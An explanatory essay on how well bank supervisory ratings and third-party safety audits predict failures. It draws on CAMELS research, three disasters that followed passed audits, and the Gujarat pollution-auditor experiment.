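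Much of a rating can be predicted from a bank's accounts, though. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to predict supervisory ratings from public information alone. Six financial ratios explained about 68% of the variation in ratings, and adding all their other variables, including market prices, raised this only to 71%. The unexplained variation could reflect supervisors' private knowledge, but some of it probably reflects the examiner's own judgment. Correia and colleagues cite research showing that CAMELS ratings depend partly on the lead examiner's discretion.

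Because of this overlap, how to use the likelihood ratios depends on what the reader already knows. Dividing the odds of failure by 13 is right for someone who knows nothing else about the bank. A reader who has already lowered the odds because the accounts show healthy income and slow loan growth should divide by less, since they already know most of the good news in the rating.

### Limits of the failure record

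The 96% partly reflects supervisors' role in deciding which banks fail. If an examiner concludes that a bank's loans are worth less than it claims, the bank has to recognise the loss. That can reduce its equity so much that its composite rating goes to 5 and regulators close it. The examiner's judgement has then produced both the rating and the failure that the rating "predicts". Correia and colleagues found that banks almost always close on a Friday, following a supervisory decision, and that sudden withdrawals by depositors very rarely come first. In the abstract of a July 2026 revision of *Supervising Failing Banks*, they emphasise that failures typically result from supervisors' decisions to close banks on the basis of their book equity, the value left in the accounts after subtracting debts.

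Examiners influence the accounts as well. Banks often correct their published figures just after an examination, and these corrections can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. Predicting failure from accounts instead of ratings therefore still relies on examiners. The authors warn that accounts might predict failure less well if examiners checked them less.

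Supervisors also examine failing banks more often and for longer. Examinations of a surviving bank are 420 days apart on average, compared with 177 days in a failing bank's last year. A failing bank's last examinations take an average of 51 days, compared with 31 for all banks. Ratings predict failure best in the year when examiners are most thorough, so their accuracy in that year is a poor guide to how well a grade from a light routine review would predict it.

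Closure decisions make bad ratings look more informative than they are, while banks that avoid failure because of a bad rating make the ratings look less informative. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The failures in the sample are also very similar. The typical failing bank had about $240 million in assets, roughly a thousandth of SVB's size. Loan losses weakened these banks over about five years, while their equity fell by about seven percentage points as a share of assets. The paper reports 536 US bank failures between 2008 and 2022, so most of those in the sample must come from the financial crisis and its aftermath. Hundreds of these banks failed because of the same collapse in property prices, so their failures are not independent tests of the ratings. Ratings have a good short-range record for small banks with bad loans, but very little record for large banks that lose their deposits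 in two days.

All this research tests how well ratings predict failure, and failure is a poor measure of weak controls. Examiners could achieve an AUC of 96% by looking at capital, loans and earnings while ignoring controls.

### How quickly ratings go stale

A bank keeps its rating until examiners give it a new one. Examinations are 420 days apart on average, so a surviving bank's rating is typically about seven months old, and older if you count the time examiners take to issue it.

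Cole and Gunther (1995) asked when a bank's examination rating becomes "stale". They compared ratings (then called CAMEL, because the sixth component did not yet exist) with a statistical model that predicted failure from public accounts alone. The model was much like part of a system that the Fed had introduced in 1993 to monitor banks between examinations. They noted that predicting failure is not a rating's main purpose, but that it is a convenient way to measure how quickly the information in a rating goes out of date. Once a rating was more than two quarters old, as the typical rating of a healthy bank is, the accounts usually predicted the bank's survival better.

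Hirtle and Lopez (1999) are more favourable to old ratings. They found that a rating adds useful information to a bank's current accounts for 6 to 12 quarters, according to Lopez's summary of CAMELS research. The two findings are compatible because, after a year, a rating can be a worse guide than the latest accounts and still contain something they lack, such as an examiner's view of the loan files.

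But the age of the ratings explains only part of their weakness as predictors. Correia and colleagues repeated their predictions using only fresh ratings, from dates on which an examination took place, and got similar results. This suggests that ratings predict poorly over long periods mainly because examiners describe a bank's present condition, and a bank that will fail in five years often looks fine today.

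Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) found that supervisors learn some things about bank holding companies before stock investors or bond rating agencies do, but that supervisors' assessments generally predicted the companies' performance less accurately than stock and bond market indicators did. Berger and Davies (1998) found that share prices move before upgrades but after downgrades. This suggests that investors learn good news without the examiners' help, and that the inside information in a rating is mostly bad news. The finding fits the likelihood ratios, which also show that a bad grade is much more informative than a good one.

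### Does the Management component measure controls?

The Management component is more relevant to a bank's controls than the composite rating is. But it is harder to show that the Management component measures controls than that the composite predicts failure, because researchers have a list of failed banks but no comparable list of banks with weak controls.

Some evidence suggests that the components are useful. Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, estimated the risk that a bank fails at each moment, given that it has survived so far. Composite and component ratings both helped to explain that risk, and a one-grade difference mattered more at some points on the scale than at others. In later data from Correia and colleagues, for instance, compared with a 1, a 4 adds about two percentage points to the chance of failure within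 a year and a 5 adds about 19.

Correia and colleagues also traced each component rating in the years before failure and found that all six got worse. They report that capital, asset quality and earnings deteriorated most often, as one would expect when loans go bad, and that liquidity ratings moved more slowly.

When a bank's Management rating worsens along with its other ratings, examiners may have noticed poor management that caused the bank's losses, or they may have marked the managers down because the bank was already losing money. Only the first kind of downgrade contains information about controls that a reader could not get from the accounts. Strong earnings can also make the rating more favourable, as they did at SVB.

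A fair test would compare banks with similar accounts and the same ratings on the other five components, to see whether those with worse Management ratings later have more of the events that controls are meant to prevent, such as frauds, breached limits and errors in reported figures. If Management ratings usually worsened before losses appeared, they would not just be a reaction to the losses. Predicting failure would not be enough, because a Management rating that merely copied the capital rating would also predict failure.

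Even if a test succeeded, the grade would still combine several different things. Under the existing rules, examiners consider management depth and succession plans, how the bank responds to recommendations from auditors and supervisors, and its willingness to serve the legitimate banking needs of its community. They often also consider findings from specialist reviews of technology, money laundering and consumer compliance. An outsider who somehow learned that a bank had a 3 for Management could not tell whether it got that grade because its chief executive has no successor or because nobody enforces its trading limits.

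### The 2026 proposal to reduce its weight

In May 2026 the FFIEC (2026) proposed changing both the Management component and its influence on the composite. The plan covers more than 8,500 institutions and is the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026) lists the main changes to Management:

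- Examiners would no longer give management "special consideration" when they set the composite rating.
- They would stop grading succession, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, and service to the community.
- They would generally give a 3 or worse for weak risk management only when it results in material financial risk to the bank. Unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or significant breaches of the law could still justify such a grade.

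FDIC chairman Travis Hill argued that the proposed changes to the CAMELS rating system would shift the emphasis from a bank's process for managing risks to the factors that materially affect its financial condition, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). The FFIEC also wanted to keep any single component from disproportionately influencing the composite rating. Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FFIEC and oversees supervision at the Fed, promised more "quantitative factors" and more predictable supervision.

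The prediction results give this case some support. If a few figures from a bank's accounts predict failure two to five years ahead better than the composite rating does, examiners who want to foresee failures should pay more attention to income, funding and loan growth. But anyone can get those figures without an examiner. Supervisors send examiners into a bank to learn what the accounts leave out, and a composite that followed the accounts more closely would add less to them.

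Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, supported the direction of the plan but objected that it did not do enough about "double counting". He argued that each component must provide "distinct, incremental value", and that the Management rating has historically repeated deficiencies that other components already captured. He has a good statistical point. Suppose that a 4 for asset quality multiplies the odds of failure by 5, and a 4 for management does the same. If examiners reach the two grades independently, together they multiply the odds by 25. If examiners marked management down only because the loans had gone bad, the right multiplier is still 5, and giving the management grade special weight would count the bad loans twice.

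Regulators could reduce double counting by giving the Management rating less influence, or by making examiners use it to grade what the other components miss, such as whether staff respect the bank's limits and whether managers fix the problems that auditors report. The proposal mostly does the first, and its threshold of material financial risk might make the overlap worse. If weak controls can seldom lead to a Management rating of 3 until they create a material financial risk, the capital, asset quality or liquidity grade will often soon reflect the same risk.

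Critics of the change object that it discards early warnings. A low Management rating would be most useful in the years before weak controls cost the bank money. Losing the factor on responsiveness to auditors and supervisors is a real loss, because whether a bank fixes known faults is among the few things in CAMELS that bear directly on whether its controls operate. At SVB, the length of time that findings stayed open was one of the better signs of trouble. Removing succession and community service from the grade is easier to defend, since neither is much evidence of a bank's controls.

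How much early warning would be lost depends on how examiners interpret "material financial risk". A risk can be material before it causes a loss. SVB's interest-rate exposure would have qualified under a sensible reading by early 2022, and its examiners might have felt freer to act on it under the new approach. An examiner who waits for the risk to appear in earnings would act too late. The existing system didn't prevent this mistake at SVB either, even though it gives special consideration to management.

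The FFIEC finalized the revision on 4 December 2026. Its announcement describes ratings that focus on factors that materially affect a bank's finances, but does not mention whether the final version keeps every proposed change to Management. The FFIEC can only recommend that its member agencies adopt the system. According to Newsroom America, Gould said the same day that the revision had strengthened the link between ratings and safety and soundness, and that the OCC expected to issue its own proposal shortly.

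The likelihood ratios from 2000 to 2023 will no longer apply once agencies adopt a new scale. The Fed has already changed its separate rating system for large banks, and more of them count as well managed as a result (American Banker, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). New criteria can raise ratings even if the banks have not changed. Suppose 95% of survivors and 70% of banks within five years of failure had a 1 or 2 under the new CAMELS definitions. A good rating would then divide the five-year odds of failure by about 1.4 instead of 1.7. Bad ratings would be rarer and might be even stronger evidence than they are now, but researchers will need several years of new ratings, and some failures, to test this.

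## What does it show when a firm passes a safety audit and then has a disaster?

Researchers can compare a bank's grades with its fate because regulators keep records of both. Nobody keeps a similar record for safety audits, so the public argument about them relies heavily on a few famous cases. Three of them are a garment factory, a melon farm and a mining dam:

| | Ali Enterprises, Karachi | Jensen Farms, Colorado | Dam B1, Brumadinho, Brazil |
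|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | A subcontractor of RINA, an Italian certifier | A subcontractor of Primus Labs, a US food auditor | TÜV SÜD, a German inspection firm |
| Criteria | SA8000, a standard for working conditions | Primus Labs' audit of packing facilities | Official requirements for dam stability |
| Client | The factory, as is usual for SA8000 | The farm | Vale, the mine's owner |
| Result | Certificate, 20 August 2012 | 96%, "superior", 25 July 2011 | Declared stable, September 2018 |
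| Disaster | Fire, 11 September 2012 | Listeria outbreak, from late summer 2011 | Collapse, 25 January 2019 |
| Deaths | About 260 | 33 | 270 |
| Main fault | The inspection missed conditions on site | The standard did not cover the hazard | Engineers approved a dam they doubted, with contracts at stake |

### Ali Enterprises: an inspection that missed the conditions on site

SA8000 covers nine areas, including child labour, minimum wages, and health and safety, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. Social Accountability International created the standard in 1997 but leaves inspections to certifiers accredited by a related organisation. RINA, one of these certifiers, issued Ali Enterprises' certificate.

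RINA's own staff never visited the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. RINA subcontracted the audits to RI&CA, a company with no accreditation of its own, which carried them out in June and July 2012. The campaign is a labour-rights group that later joined a complaint against RINA, so this account comes from one side of a dispute.

Police estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building when it caught fire. A federal report, as the campaign summarises it, found that the factory had no fire alarms and that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Grilles covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

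RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited but no longer did two months later. In a March 2013 letter, it also said that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans. Some of this could be true, since a manager can lock a door in a moment. Dawn's *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case* (2026) reports that a defence lawyer told Pakistan's Supreme Court that year that the factory's owner had allegedly ordered three gates locked at some time before the fire. But it is much harder to believe that the grilles, the mezzanine and the lack of alarms all dated from those two months. The inspectors probably overlooked some of these or did not think them serious enough to refuse a certificate.

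The auditors may also have seen a factory that managers had prepared for them. One survivor who had worked there for five years told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors visited. Others recalled that managers had threatened to fire them unless they lied to auditors about their conditions. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reports that the SA8000 audit covered a company's policies, procedures and documentation. An inspector could not learn from these whether a door stays locked on an ordinary working day.

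Other auditors had approved the factory too. Its main known customer was KiK, a German clothing retailer. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an independent third party audited the factory four times until "no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. The two sets of audits don't necessarily confirm each other, because both sets of auditors could have seen the same staged conditions. Repeating an audit until it finds no faults can get the faults fixed, but it can also teach a factory what auditors look for.

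The criminal courts concentrated on who started the fire. In September 2020 an anti-terrorism court sentenced two members of the MQM, a political party, to death for arson. Prosecutors claimed the factory's owners had refused to pay extortion money. The Sindh High Court upheld the sentences in 2023 and set aside the life terms of four factory employees. The Supreme Court acquitted both men on 10 June 2026. The court noted in its detailed judgment that the original case had been against the owners and managers for allegedly failing to provide adequate safety measures, and that prosecutors changed their account about two and a half years later, according to Dawn's *State bound to protect life, enforce law, carry out fair probe*. Usama (2026) reported in *Baldia factory fire case* that the forensic evidence did not prove that anyone had used chemicals to spread the fire. Abbasi (2026) reported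 in *SC dismisses Sindh govt’s review pleas in Baldia factory fire case* that the provincial government asked the court to review the acquittals and that the court refused in October.

Fourteen years after the fire, no conviction for starting it still stands. If it was arson, the auditors could hardly have predicted it. But they could have noticed that the workers had no alarm and too few ways out, which is dangerous however a fire starts.

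In September 2018, survivors, unions and campaign groups complained about RINA's role to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints about multinational companies under OECD guidelines. According to the OECD, the complainants signed a settlement after mediation, but RINA refused to. The office's final statement of December 2020 recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture "without any implication in terms of liability" and check more carefully in high-risk countries. The office did not publish the conciliator's report because RINA did not consent (Italy National Contact Point, 2020), so the public has no official finding on what the inspectors saw.

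KiK made the largest payment to the families. It agreed in 2016 to provide $5.15 million on top of an earlier $1 million. SAI and RINA had paid them nothing by the time the campaign wrote its timeline, but SAI stopped certifiers from subcontracting audits in Pakistan.

### Jensen Farms: a standard that did not cover the hazard

At Jensen Farms, the auditor noted the problem on the front page of his report, but the scoring rules did not count it. The best account is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). Committee staff based it on documents and interviews with the farm, its distributor, the auditors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

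Large retailers required their growers to be audited. One retailer supplied a list of about ten acceptable auditors, and the farm hired Primus Labs from that list. Primus subcontracted the audit to a smaller firm, Bio Food Safety. In August 2010 that firm's president, Jerry Walzel, gave the farm's packing facility a score of 95%. At the time, the farm cooled its melons in recirculating water that contained chlorine, which kills bacteria.

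The Jensen brothers, who owned the farm, asked how they could improve. They told the committee's staff that Walzel called the cooler a potential food safety "hotspot" and advised them to consider other equipment. They bought machinery that had been used to process potatoes and began washing the melons in water without chlorine. Walzel said he couldn't remember whether he had given any advice. He had also worked for the farm as a consultant. An FDA official, a former auditor, told the staff that auditors who give such advice have an inherent conflict of interest.

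Another auditor from Bio Food Safety came on 25 July 2011 and inspected the facility for about four hours. He listed three major deficiencies, three minor ones and five other instances of non-compliance. The major ones were wooden surfaces on the packing tables, no hot water for washing hands, and doors left open to pests. He noted that the wash water contained "no anti-microbial solution". The farm scored 96%, one point more than it had scored when it used chlorine in the wash water.

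The auditor deducted nothing for the water because Primus's policy was to take off points only for breaches of FDA regulations. The FDA had only guidance for melons, including a draft from July 2009. Walzel told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions" and regulations are law. Primus's president said his audits checked whether a client met the industry's baseline standards and were not meant to raise them.

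FDA officials said that the second-hand machinery and the unchlorinated water were two probable causes of the outbreak, and that the farm could probably have prevented it by following the guidance. The auditor may still have applied his criteria correctly, because the standard the farm met did not require a control against the bacteria that killed its customers. A more honest auditor or a longer visit would not have changed the score under those rules.

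The audit also did not include a direct test for listeria. When FDA inspectors arrived unannounced on 10 September, they took 39 samples around the facility and found listeria in 13. They had a large advantage, since people were already ill and the inspectors knew what to look for. But a few swabs in July might have revealed more than the whole checklist, and Primus told the committee's staff that buyers would start to require them.

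The committee also obtained the pass rate for all of Primus's audits, which numbered about 15,000 a year. In 2010 it was 98.7%. A pass rate this high limits how much a reader can learn from a pass. Suppose that 10% of the sites had a serious weakness. Even if the 1.3% that failed were all weak sites, the audits would have detected only 13% of the weak sites. The likelihood ratio for a pass would then be 0.87, so a reader who learned that a site had passed should lower their estimate of the chance of a serious weakness from 10% to about 8.8%.

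That calculation uses an invented base rate. If only 2% of sites had a serious weakness, the same pass rate would be consistent with auditors who caught most of them. Sites may also fix their faults before an audit they expect, which would raise the pass rate by making the sites safer. But a pass rarely led to further repairs. The distributor's executives could not remember a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to "go back and fix things".

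The committee's report listed 146 illnesses and 30 deaths by January 2012. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later raised the death count to 33. In October 2013 the brothers pleaded guilty to misdemeanour charges of introducing adulterated food into interstate commerce, and in January 2014 a federal court sentenced them to five years' probation, including six months of home detention.

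### Brumadinho: a judgement made with contracts at stake

Dam B1 held tailings, the wet waste left after a mine extracts its ore. Vale and the mine's earlier owners had raised the dam in stages from 18 metres to 86, building the later stages on waste from earlier years. The danger in such a dam is liquefaction, in which waterlogged material suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. When the dam failed, about 9.7 million cubic metres poured out in less than five minutes, according to BTW Media, which cited the technical panel that Vale's lawyers commissioned.

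A dam's factor of safety is the strength available to resist a slide divided by the strength needed to prevent one. At 1, the dam is on the point of failure. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that TÜV SÜD's analysis gave 1.09 for the case in which water cannot drain from the waste quickly enough, which means the dam had an estimated 9% more strength than it needed. Even this estimate depended on unreliable water-pressure readings, and none of the instruments that measure the dam's tilt had been installed correctly. The engineers also had no information about what might trigger liquefaction.

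TÜV SÜD's staff wrote in a May 2018 email that "everything points that it won't pass", and in another two days later that the results left them "in a very vulnerable position", according to Fox News (2019). Investigators who seized the firm's emails and documents found that its analyses did not meet the official safety level for certification, according to a BBC report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The staff got round this by attaching conditions to the certificate, such as a ban on explosions near the dam, even though explosions are common around mines. They declared the dam stable in September 2018.

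The engineers knew more than the declaration revealed. Someone who had read their full report might have seen how small the margin was, but a declaration records only whether a dam is stable. TÜV SÜD's declaration therefore left out what a regulator or a family living downstream most needed to know, which was that the safety factor was only 1.09 and that even this figure was uncertain.

BBC's *Brazil dam* reports that Vale dismissed two companies that had refused to approve the dam, though many accounts mention only one earlier consultancy that refused to sign the declaration. Fox News also gives the number as two, but the reports may not be independent, since both draw on material from the same investigation. If they are right, Vale had three opinions on the dam and the public saw only the favourable one. A favourable opinion is much weaker evidence when the client can keep asking until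 it gets one. If each of three firms would wrongly approve an unsafe dam 20% of the time, and their errors were independent, a client who could try all three would get an approval almost half the time (1 − 0.8³, or 49%).

Why TÜV SÜD signed is less certain. It had three contracts with Vale, and according to Construction Briefing, critics allege that it approved the dam because it feared losing them. The BBC found some evidence that the inspectors worried about the contracts, but left open whether Vale had pressured them. The experiments in the next section are better evidence of whether such incentives change what auditors report.

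TÜV SÜD has said that the declaration described the dam's condition when the document was sent to Vale. Its chief executive, Axel Stepken, said that Vale was responsible for safety and that nobody knew what had happened at the dam between September and January, according to Insurance Journal's *German Firm Quits Safety Inspection Business Following Brazilian Dam Collapse* (2019). He mentioned heavy equipment, which the firm's report had warned against. RINA made a similar defence after the fire in Karachi. This defence is fair if conditions did change, but the emails show that TÜV SÜD's own staff had doubts about the dam before they approved it.

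Later inquiries disagree about what set off the collapse. The panel of experts attributed it to gradual movement inside the dam and heavy rain, while Brazil's Federal Police concluded in 2021 that exploratory drilling had triggered it. Either way, the waste liquefied, the danger that the engineers' emails had discussed. The panel also found that Vale and its consultants knew the water level was too high and were slowly lowering it. They were less aware that iron had made the waste brittle, one panel member told reporters, according to Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019).

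In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. In 2021 Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities. In 2023 it agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams. Neither settlement determined whether the individual engineers were guilty.

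### What three disasters cannot show

The three cases show that passing an audit does not guarantee safety. They also show that assessments can fail in different ways, which need different remedies. Unannounced visits might have helped in Karachi but would have changed nothing in Colorado, where the auditor had already seen the wash water. A stricter standard might have helped in Colorado, but the dam at Brumadinho had already failed to meet the standard that applied.

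These three cases cannot show how often audits go wrong, because each is famous for a disaster that followed a passed audit. A fire in an uncertified factory does not become a story about auditing, and neither does a small fire in a certified factory where the alarm rings and everyone leaves through an unlocked door.

Suppose that over ten years, five of 10,000 certified factories have a fatal fire, as do 20 of 10,000 similar factories without a certificate. A journalist could write five damning stories about the certificates even though the certified factories had a quarter of the risk. If 20 factories in each group had fatal fires, a certificate would be useless as a guide to the risk, but the individual stories would read much the same.

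Hindsight also affects how people interpret the documents, as it did with SVB's findings. An engineer's email saying that a dam "won't pass" is weaker evidence if engineers often write such emails about dams that are still standing. Investigators rarely seize the correspondence about those dams, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

Some evidence from the disasters covers other sites, including Primus's pass rate and a letter that TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale in March 2019, which the BBC quotes. TÜV SÜD listed nine dams and said its experts could not confirm that any of them was stable, because the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". This suggests that the fault at Brumadinho also affected other dams. But TÜV SÜD wrote the letter weeks after a fatal collapse, when it had strong reason to be cautious, and being unable to confirm that a dam is stable is different from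 finding that it is unsafe.

### Do certified workplaces have fewer injuries?

A better test compares certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, whether or not anything went wrong there. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, made this comparison for OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace health and safety, since replaced by ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 required certain processes and procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate, so it was largely unknown whether certified workplaces were safer.

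The working-paper version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes how the researchers matched private records from some of the world's largest certification companies to detailed injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study included about 300 certified establishments, according to BSI, which sells such certifications. Matching matters because a chemical plant and an office have very different injury rates regardless of certification.

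Certified workplaces might have fewer injuries for two reasons:

- **Selection:** workplaces that are already safer may be more likely to seek certification, perhaps because they have less to fix.
- **Improvement:** a workplace may become safer because it has to meet the standard and satisfy an auditor.

The study found that safer workplaces were more likely to adopt the standard, and that their injuries then fell further relative to those of comparable workplaces. BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* puts the reduction at 20%.

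This reduction is worthwhile for the people who work there, but a certificate is still modest evidence about any one firm. If a workplace would otherwise have four injuries a year, a 20% reduction lowers its five-year total from 20 to 16. Chance alone often produces a difference that large between two equally safe workplaces.

The result also needs some caution because the researchers did not assign certificates at random. A firm that appoints a keen new safety manager may seek certification and reduce its injuries in the same year, and the manager's work could then be mistaken for an effect of the certificate. Employers also record their own injuries. Certification might lead them to record more of the minor ones, which would hide some of the benefit, or give them a reason to report fewer, which would exaggerate it. Certifiers, who have a commercial interest in the findings, have promoted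 them enthusiastically. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In six Iranian companies, injury rates were no lower in the years when a company had the certificate.

### What happens when inspectors choose workplaces at random?

California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random, which removes the selection problem. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. It measured injuries mainly from workers' compensation claims.

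The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their total injury costs were 26% lower. These estimates imply that the average injury cost about 18% less (0.74 ÷ 0.906 = 0.82), so the inspections may have reduced serious injuries as well as minor ones. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

The inspected workplaces were chosen at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from safer firms volunteering. The study is therefore better evidence that inspection improves safety than the comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces is. But the inspectors worked for the government and could order repairs and impose fines. A private auditor whom the client can replace may have less effect.

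The California study also measures the effect of being inspected, whatever the inspector concluded. It does not show that workplaces with a clean report were safer than workplaces with violations. If, for example, every factory repairs its alarms before an inspector arrives and then passes, the inspections have made all of them safer, but a buyer cannot use the results to choose between them.

A retailer choosing between two suppliers benefits from a certificate if certified suppliers are safer, whether certification made them safer or they were safer already. A government considering compulsory certification should care only about whether it improves safety, because once every firm must have a certificate, holding one no longer identifies the firms that would have volunteered.

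Both studies mostly measure ordinary injuries such as cuts, falls and strained backs, because these are common enough to count. Disasters like those at Karachi and Brumadinho are too rare to appear in samples of a few hundred workplaces. Preventing them also often requires different controls, so a factory can reduce its cuts and falls for years while keeping its fire exits locked.

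## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The firm that declared the Brumadinho dam stable had three contracts with the dam's owner. Nobody can test whether its engineers would have refused to sign if the firm had not had those contracts. But in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred industrial plants, then checked what those auditors reported.

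### Why an auditor might be lenient

A factory that must file a clean safety report every year picks its auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the factory's business to a rival, and other factories may hear about it. One who overlooks the fault will probably be hired again next year. Factories will gradually move to auditors who notice fewer faults, even if nobody offers a bribe and every auditor honestly reports what they see.

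A factory that only wants a pass also has no reason to pay for careful work, so an auditor can win its business by skipping measurements and charging less.

An auditor's reputation gives it a reason to be honest. If customers and regulators learn that it passes bad factories, they may stop accepting its reports. Suppose an auditor has 15 clients who all pay the same fee. If an honest report would lose it one client, and the regulator would ban it for a false one, lying risks 15 fees to save one. Lying pays only if the regulator's chance of finding out is below 1 in 15, or about 7%. But if all 15 clients want leniency, honesty would also cost the auditor all 15 fees, so the threat of a ban does little to deter lying.

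Reputation alone is most likely to keep auditors honest when readers can quickly find out that a report was wrong and have influence over which auditors get work. Someone who certifies the weight of grain shipments can meet both conditions, because any buyer with a scale can check and complain. A dam inspector doesn't meet the first condition, because a weak dam may stand for decades.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, expect reputation to do more to keep reports reliable in markets with only a few large auditors. But they add that recent US history suggests this isn't enough without a regulator's oversight, even in very concentrated markets. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid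 agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants in 1996 because the regulator's inspections seemed to have failed. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The report went to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

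The rules already included some common safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

Even so, plants paid only about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so its reviews were mostly a formality, which lowered the risk of writing a false report.

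Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an alternative. Their experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors under these rules. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
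2. Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant. This covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which plants would get one.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

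To detect false reports under the usual system, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some of the other 240 plants near the end of the second year. They didn't tell those plants' auditors that this might happen.

The most striking readings are for dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and they put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checkers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors had apparently made up readings that would pass without attracting attention, rather than honestly recording plants that clean up only as much as the law requires. They also missed some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

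Across all the pollutants, the auditors and the back-checkers compared as follows:

| Share of readings within the limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also made a report of compliance much more informative. Under the usual system, at least 34% of the readings that auditors reported as within the limit were really over it (29 ÷ 85), compared with at least about 8% under the reform. If auditors never reported a compliant plant as over the limit, a report of compliance reduced the odds of a violation by a factor of about 1.5 under the usual system and about 7 under the reform. These figures assume that the back-checks show how much a plant was polluting when it was audited, although pollution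 can change between the two visits.

The reform changed how the same audit firms reported, rather than simply attracting better ones. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked at a plant under the reformed system. At least in Gujarat, different incentives did much to make auditors impartial, although earlier research had suggested that auditors find impartiality psychologically impossible when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

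Some false reporting continued at the reformed plants, where auditors reported 39% of dust readings in the narrow band below the limit and back-checkers found only 14% there. Each year, about 30% of the reformed plants filed no audit, a similar share to that under the usual system. The plants that filed no audit may have included the worst polluters.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution at the reformed plants was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary from plant to plant. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11.

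The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit faced little risk from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

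Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call the numbers "far from definitive". They followed the plants for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Which change made the difference?

Every reformed plant got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. There were too few plants to test each measure alone.

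Auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy a year after the other reforms started. The pollution they reported at reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

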